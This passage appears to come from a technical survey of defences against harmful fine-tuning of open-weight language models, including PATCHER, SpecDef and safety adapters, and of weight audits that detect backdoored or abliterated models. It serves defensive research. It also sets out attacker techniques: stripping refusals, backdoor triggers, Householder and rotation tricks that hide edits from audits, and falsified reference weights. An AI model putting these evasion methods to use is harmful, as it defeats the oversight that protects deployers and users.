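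In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested reattachment with additive adapters. They slightly degraded a safe model, trained a LoRA adapter to restore its safe behaviour, and kept the adapter only for the most useful layers. They then attached it to versions of the model fine-tuned on four ordinary language tasks. For each version, they trained only one number per selected layer, which set the adapter's strength in that layer.

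Across five models, task training raised the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 7.7 points, and the adapter then lowered it by 11.5. Task accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. The average reduction in ASR ranged from 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B to 21.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. ASR often ended below its level before task training, so the adapter partly added new safety training rather than only restoring what the model had lost. With the adapter, many of the models still answered around 30% of harmful requests.

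A provider that keeps the weights on its own machines can reattach such an adapter after every customer's job, and the customer cannot remove it. The provider would still need to test each combination. *SafeGene* covers only benign task training, so its results are weak evidence about a customer who deliberately trains the model to give harmful answers.

A provider could also add a module that reads the base model's internal representations, as *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) proposes. Lee and colleagues' probe could still distinguish most harmful prompts after fine-tuning had destroyed refusal, so such a module might keep working when the model's own refusals fail.

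With open weights, the same separability works against the developer, because a user can leave out the safety adapter. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this only if the developer does not also release the version without safety training. A well-meaning user can reattach the adapter, but Perin and colleagues point out that an attacker has no reason to restore safety.

Users also download task adapters made by strangers. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) points out that if the base model has never learned to refuse, the adapter alone determines whether the combination is safe. The paper studies a translator that corrects an unsafe adapter's weights, and finds that such a translator can lower ASR by moving every adapter to the same generic safe region, which erases the adapter's expertise. A low ASR after repair is therefore not enough to show that the repair worked.

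### Hardening against simulated attacks

Hardening trains a model so that its refusals survive later fine-tuning, often by simulating the attack in advance. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces one such method, PATCHER, which alternates between attack and defence. In the attack stage, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. In the defence stage, it adjusts the original weights θ to minimise

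½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers. This trains the model to answer safely both with its current weights and with the weights that the attack would produce.

Suppose the attack lowers the small harm detector's response from 3 to 1.5, below the refusal threshold of 2. The defence stage would raise the original response above 3.5, so that the same attack would leave it above 2. But an attack that starts from the new weights may change them differently, so PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times. It uses each δ for 1,000 defence steps because simulating a new attack for every step would take too much compute.

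The paper compares PATCHER with ordinary supervised safety training and three earlier hardening methods. Vaccine trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal vectors, Booster simulates a single attack step, and TAR simulates many steps but recomputes the attack as it goes. In the main test, the attacker fully fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 200 harmful answers mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The average attack success rate over three benchmarks was 51% after ordinary safety training, 64% with Vaccine, 55% with Booster, 88% with TAR and 21% with PATCHER. TAR's result may be unrepresentative because the team shortened its training to match the budget of the other methods.

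### Does the protection carry over to LoRA?

PATCHER simulates attacks that use full fine-tuning, so its protection might not extend to attacks that use LoRA. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) after attacks with each form of update at two learning rates.

| Safety training | Full, 0.00001 | LoRA r = 32, 0.00001 | LoRA r = 128, 0.00001 | Full, 0.00005 | LoRA r = 32, 0.00005 | LoRA r = 128, 0.00005 |
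|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 1.3% | 8.9% | 79.9% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 16.5% | 51.0% | 68.3% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 0.4% | 12.0% | 82.4% | 62.7% | 74.2% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 0.7% | 10.3% | 64.4% | 61.0% | 63.3% |

At the lower rate, PATCHER's 30-point advantage over ordinary safety training disappears with LoRA, because ordinary safety training already survives that attack and leaves almost nothing to improve. The PATCHER model also learned less mathematics from the LoRA attack, reaching 17% to 20% accuracy, compared with 30% after full fine-tuning.

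At the higher learning rate, PATCHER still has the lowest ASR with both forms, but that ASR is above 60%. It is 16 points lower than with ordinary training under full fine-tuning, and 7 or 11 points lower under LoRA. PATCHER therefore still gives some protection, but much less than the main result suggests. Most of the loss comes from the learning rate, since PATCHER also fails against full fine-tuning at that rate.

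The size of PATCHER's advantage is uncertain even in the main test. PATCHER led ordinary training by 30 points when Qwen3-Max judged the answers, but by only 3 to 6 points when four other models did. It ranked first with every judge, but an open-weight developer can't tell from these results whether it prevents most of the damage or only a little.

### Why large singular values force small steps

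*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, which rewrites the weights directly instead of finding hardened weights by training, as PATCHER does. The rewritten model gives the same answers but is much harder to train. SpecDef relies on the fact that gradient descent must take small steps where the loss curves sharply.

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½Lx², where L is the curvature. A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηL. If L = 100 and η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step. If η = 0.03, the factor is −2, so x goes from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8, and training diverges. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2/L, and the direction with the highest curvature sets this limit for the whole model. At η = 0.01, x shrinks by only 1% per step in a direction where the curvature is 1.

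Large weights create steep directions because layers multiply each other. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, b and c, its output is y = cb, and its loss is ½(y − 1)². When b and c are both 1, the output is correct and the steepest curvature is b² + c² = 2, so the learning rate must be below 1. If b is 1,000 and c is 0.001, the output is still 1, but the curvature is about a million and the limit falls to 0.000002. At that learning rate, any other weight with ordinary curvature would hardly move.

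Adam, whose steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, does not avoid the problem. At a learning rate of 0.00001, one step in c changes the output by 0.01 if b is 1,000 and by 10 if b is 1,000,000.

Rosati and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of matrices. The steepest curvature is at least the product of a weight matrix's largest singular value, singular values from the surrounding parts of the network, and two cosines that measure how closely their directions align. Raising the largest singular value therefore raises this lower bound, unless the directions are perpendicular.

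An orthogonal update cannot provide this kind of protection, because it leaves the singular values unchanged. It could affect curvature by changing the cosines, but cosines cannot exceed 1, while singular values have no upper limit.

### How compensating layers preserve the output

SpecDef multiplies a matrix's leading singular values by a factor α and adds a layer that divides the output by α along the same directions. For the small matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), a factor of 1,000 gives W′ with rows (3000, 0) and (0, 1). The compensating layer C has rows (0.001, 0) and (0, 1), so

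CW′ = W

and every input still produces the same output, apart from rounding. For a larger matrix W = UΣVᵀ, the new matrix is W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ, where Σ′ contains the enlarged singular values, and C = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ. No nonlinear step comes between W′ and C, so the cancellation works for all inputs.

Rosati and colleagues enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with α at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than about one point. The method requires no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

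### Measured slowing and collapse

In small test networks with layers only six units wide, larger singular values increased both the curvature and the number of steps that gradient descent needed. In language models, Rosati and colleagues mostly measured collapse rather than slower learning. The next table shows the average number of steps over three runs when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful answers. They stopped each run when over 60% of answers were harmful or when the model's perplexity had doubled, which they counted as collapse.

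| Learning rate | Unprotected | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.000001 | 293 | 33, some collapsed | 13, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 13, some collapsed | 10, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 10, some collapsed | 10, all collapsed | 10, all collapsed |

Rosati and colleagues count collapse as a successful defence, since an attacker wants a working model. But SpecDef also enlarges gradients, so at moderate values of α some runs may have learned harmful answers faster than the unprotected model. The speed-up was clear when SpecDef was applied to a model already hardened with RepNoise, an earlier method that makes a model's internal representations of harmful prompts resemble random noise. At the lowest learning rate, the RepNoise model gave under 10% harmful answers after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at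 α = 1,000, it passed 60% in about 40 steps, and no run collapsed. A developer who set α too low could therefore make a hardened model easier to attack.

SpecDef also worked against LoRA, but it needed more protected layers, and protecting only one was not enough. Without protection, GPT-OSS-20B took 193 to 580 steps of LoRA training to pass 60% harmful answers, depending on the learning rate. With five layers protected at α = 10,000, every run collapsed within 10 steps.

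Rosati and colleagues do not explain why LoRA required more layers. A plausible reason is that the learning-rate limit depends on the curvature with respect to the trained parameters. Full fine-tuning trains every weight, so protecting one layer can add directions of very high curvature. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, in selected matrices, and protecting one layer may hardly affect their curvature. Protecting several layers makes it more likely that some of LoRA's parameters become hard to change.

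Perin and colleagues attribute LoX's success to a flatter safety landscape, meaning that a given change in the weights does less damage to refusals, as measured by ASR. This does not contradict SpecDef, which steepens a different landscape, the training loss, and so makes it harder for the optimiser to change the weights without breaking the model.

### Accidental erosion and determined adversaries

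LoX would help a developer protect safety training from accidental erosion when users fine-tune on ordinary data such as Dolly. Methods that depend on the user's cooperation can also help. For example, Kim and colleagues' frozen coefficients protect refusals only if the user agrees to freeze them.

SpecDef blocks training on every kind of data, which makes it much less convenient for ordinary users. A hospital could not accidentally erase the model's refusals, but it also could not teach the model to summarise medical records. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might target only the directions used by harmful data. That could be difficult because harmful and useful training share many directions.

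PATCHER's ASR was 21% in the main test but 64% at a higher learning rate. The second figure is more relevant against an adversary who searches for the most damaging settings, as in TamperBench. Rosati and colleagues found that ten earlier methods for stopping a model from relearning dangerous biological knowledge were also less effective at higher learning rates. Several of them resisted relearning for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but at the highest, every model scored above 60% on a test of that knowledge within about 130 steps.

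SpecDef withstood those learning-rate changes, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable adversary can restore fast training using resources that grow linearly with model size. If M is the largest singular value in the protected model, the adversary can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large. For M = 1,000,000, tripling the model's size would reduce it to 100. If the defender squares M, the adversary needs only twice the model size to reach the same value.

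They tested this on a protected model that originally had 360 million parameters. Undoing the protection required a model about four times as large when α was 100,000, six times when it was one million, and ten times when it was ten million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 GB to 9.3 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These requirements might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

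The theorem covers methods that slow training by enlarging singular values. Rosati and colleagues also prove that, if the inputs are bounded and the network's other components are sufficiently smooth, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. The result means that making open weights slow to train cannot by itself guarantee security against an adversary who can pay for a larger model, though it does not rule out protections that work in other ways.

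## Auditing a fine-tuned model from its weights

Many developers use models that someone else has fine-tuned, and some want to check the weights first. In a weight audit, the auditor compares a matrix W from before fine-tuning with the matrix W′ from after it, and tries to work out what the change does and whether it is dangerous. Lost refusals are fairly easy to find without a weight audit, because anyone can send the model harmful prompts. It is harder to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. A test without the trigger will usually miss the backdoor, even though it is present in the weights.

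### Listing the directions of a low-rank update

Any update can be written as a sum of rank-one terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term adds u to the output in proportion to the input's component along v. The singular values σ rank the terms by size. With LoRA at rank 8, each matrix has at most eight terms, so an update to all 224 main matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has at most 1,792. A program can list and examine each one. Full fine-tuning can produce 4,096 terms in a single attention matrix.

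A full fine-tuning update may still have a few dominant terms. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives the simple case of gradient descent training a matrix on a single input x. Every step adds some column times xᵀ, so the total update has rank one however long training lasts. A backdoor with a fixed trigger roughly approximates this case, because the trigger produces similar vectors each time.

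### Monitoring the leading directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes ΔW for the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer and keeps the 20 leading output directions u of each. While the model runs on ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the lowest and highest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any prompt that produces a cosine outside the recorded range. A new prompt is as likely as any earlier one to set a record, so with t directions and n prompts in total, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n.

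WeightWatch was tested on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows how often it flagged a triggered conversation by the end of the model's answer, and how often it flagged ordinary conversations.

| Fine-tuning | Type of trigger | Triggered, flagged | Ordinary, flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LoRA | four types, tested separately | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | several trigger strings | 66.7% | 0.24% |
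| Full | one fixed trigger | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | two strings that must appear together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | several trigger strings | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | one fixed trigger | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak LoRA result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with unusual trigger words, the rate rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words seem to explain little of the problem. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA on comparable triggers. Monitoring can therefore work without the complete list of directions that a low rank guarantees.

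WeightWatch detects a backdoor when somebody uses it, which is too late to inform the decision to deploy the model. For audits before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. About 5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned refusals, compared with 1.6% for OLMo 7B. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. This kind of audit can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

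### Opposite results on poisoned LoRA adapters

Two 2026 studies looked for backdoors in LoRA adapters without running the fine-tuned model, and got opposite results. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and each one correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. They fitted each classifier and its threshold on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifiers use five statistics from each of the four attention matrices in layer 21: the largest singular value of ΔW, the Frobenius norm of ΔW, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread), and a measure of how many entries are extreme.

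*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could detect a backdoor from a one-page summary of the weight change. The backdoor made Gemma 3 270M, a small model fine-tuned to write code, send web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script listed the words that the weight change affected most, and GPT-6 Astra read this list with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it instead read a page comparing the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones.

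The output comparison ran both models on six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, without the trigger, and listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. The backdoor still affected these tasks. Where the correct answer continued with "test", fine-tuning raised the probability of "invalid", though usually not enough to change what the model wrote.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from which layers they covered. Half of Bulut's page describes the change in the last layer's MLP, but the adapters changed only attention matrices, so that half was empty. The other half lists words associated with the leading directions of ΔW across all layers, and it included a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters, so GPT-6 Astra had almost no evidence to work with. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured attention matrices, which their adapters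 did change, and chose a late layer where poisoned and clean adapters differed strongly. Layer 21 scored 0.79 on a combined measure of how well the two kinds could be separated, compared with 0.07 for layer 9.

The classifier also had 100 labelled examples of poisoned adapters, made with the same two kinds of trigger as the test adapters. GPT-6 Astra had no examples of backdoors, and the script had only clean fine-tunes for comparison. A classifier can learn that poisoned adapters from one source have unusually concentrated singular values without learning what those adapters do. Bulut's reader had the harder task of identifying the change and judging whether the customer had asked for it.

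LoRA directions can sometimes be read. For the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 words most strongly associated with the leading direction of one attention matrix and looked for the backdoor's output, a form of "HACKED". Its average position was 20.4 when 1% of the training data was poisoned and 4.8 when 5% was, with absence from the list counted as position 21. Bulut poisoned between 4% and 22% of the data, so weak poisoning does not explain Bulut's result of zero. The reason may be that a backdoor that always writes one conspicuous word leaves a clearer trace than one that replaces part of a web address.

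### Results on full fine-tuning

Bulut's page worked much better on full fine-tuning, which changes the last MLP too. The table gives the main results for the 270-million-parameter model.

| Change made by full fine-tuning | Flagged |
|---|---:|
| Redirect to ".invalid", the main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
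| One character changed in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful rules proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Harmless hidden rules | 0 of 16 |
| Ordinary clean fine-tuning | 7 of 320 |

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the main cases and described the change correctly in all of them. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, so its verdict depended on that evidence. It flagged only one when the description of the job allowed the redirect. But Bulut had designed the page around this backdoor, and the results for other kinds of backdoor are much weaker. A simple script reading the same page had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, against 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant. The output comparison found 46 of the 47 cases.

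The leading directions hold only part of a full fine-tuning update. In three models that Bulut examined during development, the 16 largest terms of an MLP matrix's update typically held 15% to 19% of its squared norm. Bulut therefore also had the script calculate the complete change in the last MLP's output for 115 words from the sample answers. This calculation does not depend on rank, but it covers only that MLP.

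Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem in a large repository. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a 2.2% rate means about 22 false alarms for every backdoored model. The classifier with a perfect test score produced no false positives, but 50 clean adapters per family are too few to rule out a rate of nearly 6%.

### Transfer between attacks and forms

A classifier trained on one set of adapters may fail on another. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, which *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used to retest the classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. When the classifier was trained on one attack and tested on another, its average AUROC was 0.48. AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored adapter gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

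Unfamiliar attacks explain only part of the poor performance, because for three of the four attacks the AUROC was only 0.41 to 0.64 even when the training and test adapters contained the same attack. Pitzalis and colleagues may have tested an earlier version of the classifier, since they describe it as using five statistics instead of twenty. The collection also includes only two of the four attention matrices. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the original 100% would hold for adapters from other sources.

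The Z-PEFT classifier measures singular values separately for each attention head in every layer. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on attacks left out of training. When one fine-tuning method at a time was left out instead, AUROC was at least 0.99 for plain LoRA and three close relatives but 0.26 for AdaLoRA, so the classifier usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. AdaLoRA also adds a low-rank matrix, but trains it in a form close to a singular value decomposition and adjusts the rank during training. The form of the update can therefore reverse a classifier's ranking of clean and poisoned adapters even when every update is additive and low-rank.

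Researchers also disagree about which statistics reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norms of BA perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, by contrast, found that norms were among the weakest signals, with AUROCs around 0.6 when used alone. The best signal probably depends on how each team trained its clean and poisoned adapters.

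### Detecting stripped refusals

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests an audit for abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its refusals. Abliteration usually works by finding a direction that refusals depend on and preventing layers from writing along it. The audit combines a measure of the weight difference with a measure of how differently the model's activations respond to requests it should and should not refuse. The combination separated 57 abliterated models from 37 harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the weight measure alone and 0.84 for the activation measure alone.

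Abliteration usually replaces W with (I − rrᵀ)W, where r is a unit vector. This subtracts the rank-one matrix r(rᵀW) and, if W is invertible, reduces one of its singular values to zero. An attacker could instead use the Householder reflection (I − 2rrᵀ)W, which leaves the singular values unchanged. Comparing the singular values of W and W′ would not reveal this edit, but ΔW = W′ − W still has rank one, and every column is a multiple of r. The directions changed by a low-rank orthogonal update, including one from Householder adaptation, are therefore as easy to list as those changed by a LoRA update.

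### What an auditor sees after a rotation

OFT with small blocks multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, and the resulting change is generally not low-rank. W′ has the same singular values as W, so an auditor who checks only those will not detect the update. The difference ΔW = W(R − I) can be large and have a rank of 4,096. An auditor can therefore easily see that the matrix has changed, but a few singular vectors may describe the change poorly.

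The list may even describe the original model instead of the change. For a rotation by θ in two dimensions,

ΔWΔWᵀ = W(R − I)(R − I)ᵀWᵀ = 4 sin²(θ/2) WWᵀ

so the output directions of ΔW are those of W, whatever the angle. The same holds in a larger matrix if every plane turns by the same angle. When the angles differ, the leading directions of ΔW depend both on what training rotated and on what W already stretched most. WeightWatch's success with full fine-tuning shows that a high rank need not prevent monitoring, but it does not show that the leading directions of a rotation would be informative.

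Listing the planes that R rotates, ordered by angle, would make more sense. With blocks of 32, each block has 16 planes, so a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 2,048. If training rotated only a few of them by large angles, the list could be as useful as LoRA's. An auditor who has the separate OFT adapter can calculate the planes from its generator Q. If the adapter has been merged, the auditor first has to recover R from the weights.

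### Testing for a rotation and recovering it

Since W′ = WR for some orthogonal R exactly when W′W′ᵀ = WWᵀ, an auditor who has W can test a merged model for a purely orthogonal change by measuring

‖W′W′ᵀ − WWᵀ‖ / ‖WWᵀ‖

If fine-tuning multiplied a weight matrix W on the right by an exact rotation to give W′, then W′W′ᵀ − WWᵀ is zero. For a rotation applied on the left, the same test uses W′ᵀW′ and WᵀW.

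Recovering R is a Procrustes problem, in which the auditor minimises ‖W′ − WR‖. The solution is

WᵀW′ = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

*Orthogonal Model Merging* (Yang, Shi and Liu, 2026) uses the transposed version to combine fine-tuned models. It then recovers the generator as Q = (R − I)(R + I)⁻¹, which works unless R turns some direction by exactly 180 degrees. The remainder, W′ − WR, is the part of the fine-tuned weights that the rotation R does not account for.

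For the small matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), suppose the auditor receives W′ with rows (1.5, −2.60) and (0.87, 0.5). Both WWᵀ and W′W′ᵀ have 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the change is orthogonal. The product WᵀW′ has rows (4.5, −7.79) and (0.87, 0.5). Dividing these rows by the product's singular values, 9 and 1, gives R, with rows (0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, 0.5), which is the 60-degree rotation with q = 0.58. The table compares this rotation with the additive edit that cuts the detector's entry from 3 to 1.5.

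| | Rotation by 60 degrees | Additive edit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector's response to harmful requests | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Diagonal of W′W′ᵀ | 9 and 1 | 2.25 and 1 |
| Norm of ΔW | 3.16 | 1.5 |
| Best-fitting rotation | 60 degrees | none |
| Norm left unexplained | 0 | 1.5 |

The test identifies only the form of the update. Both changes put the response below the refusal threshold of 2, but only the rotation passes, so passing is not evidence that refusals survived. A useful additive update also fails, so a failed test is not evidence of harm.

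### Rounding and approximate rotations

Exact equality is unlikely in a real model because software rounds the merged weights. In bfloat16, an entry near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. Rounding a matrix typically introduces an error of about 0.15% of its norm. If the entries behave like independent random numbers, rounding moves the test value from zero to roughly 0.0015. An additive update with 1% of the norm of W would give a clearly different value, about 0.01, but the test could not classify an update as small as the rounding error.

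Drift from orthogonality during training also makes the test less reliable. If a matrix A is only approximately orthogonal, replacing W with WA changes WWᵀ by W(AAᵀ − I)Wᵀ. The largest departure from orthogonality that Zhao and colleagues found in OFTv2 models could change WWᵀ by up to 1.4% in spectral norm. The test could therefore reject a genuine OFT adapter if its threshold is strict, or accept a small additive update if the threshold is loose.

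The Procrustes method will also find some rotation in almost any update. The unrestricted rotations of a 4096 × 4096 matrix have about half as many dimensions as the matrix has entries, so a rotation can reproduce about half the squared norm of a small random additive update. Yang and colleagues extracted substantial rotations from models not trained with OFT. An auditor who suspects OFT should check how much of the update the best rotation leaves unexplained. Fitting each group of 32 input channels separately distinguishes OFT much more clearly. Each fit then has 496 free parameters for 131,072 entries, so the best rotations would account for only about 0.4% of a random update's squared norm.

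### What merging removes

A separate adapter file shows which matrices changed and by what rule. Merging the adapter into the model discards this record, but an auditor who has the original model can subtract its weights to recover the update ΔW, apart from rounding. For LoRA, ΔW still has a few large singular values. The auditor can't recover the factors A and B, because many pairs give the same product, but can recover the directions of the product. For OFT, the auditor also needs the Procrustes step. The auditor could then gradually scale down the recovered generator to see at which angle a suspicious behaviour disappears.

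Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights helps only if the auditor can trust the original. Hurtado points out that a supplier can provide a false reference model identical to the fine-tuned one, which makes ΔW zero. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking directions from W′ alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

A rotation could also hide a different update. For example, an attacker could apply a large, harmless rotation to a model and then merge in a small LoRA backdoor, giving W′ = WR + BA. The leading singular vectors of ΔW may then mostly reflect the rotation. If R is made of small blocks, fitting it block by block and subtracting WR should leave most of BA visible. An unrestricted rotation fitted to the weights could absorb much of the backdoor too.

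Zhong and Raghunathan describe a related evasion, in which the attacker shuffles the model's hidden dimensions. Reordering a layer's outputs, and reordering the next layer's inputs to match, makes ΔW large without changing the model's answers. A shuffle is an orthogonal matrix, so if it is the only change, it passes the orthogonality test and is harmless. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the unusually large norm of ΔW would reveal the manipulation. An auditor might then estimate the shuffle, undo it and examine what remains.

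### The lack of audits for OFT and BOFT

No one appears to have published an audit of OFT or BOFT adapters. All 13,300 adapters that Sun and colleagues collected use LoRA or one of four close variants, and the studies of poisoned adapters by Bulut and by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also used LoRA. We can therefore only infer how well any of these methods would work on a rotation.

Classifiers trained on LoRA adapters would probably transfer badly to OFT adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned LoRA adapters had lower entropy than clean ones. A rank-16 LoRA update has an entropy of at most 2.8, but a rotation of a 4096 × 4096 matrix can reach 8.3. Almost any OFT adapter, whatever it had learned, would therefore look cleaner by this measure than every clean LoRA adapter. Retraining the classifiers would require clean and poisoned OFT adapters, which researchers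 could also use to test whether the rotation planes yield better statistics than the singular values of ΔW.

Bulut's output comparison does not need such a collection of poisoned adapters, because it measures how the model's predictions change, whatever the form of the update. It found more backdoors than the weight summary did for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so it is the more promising starting point for rotations. But it would miss a backdoor that changes the model's predictions only when the trigger is present.
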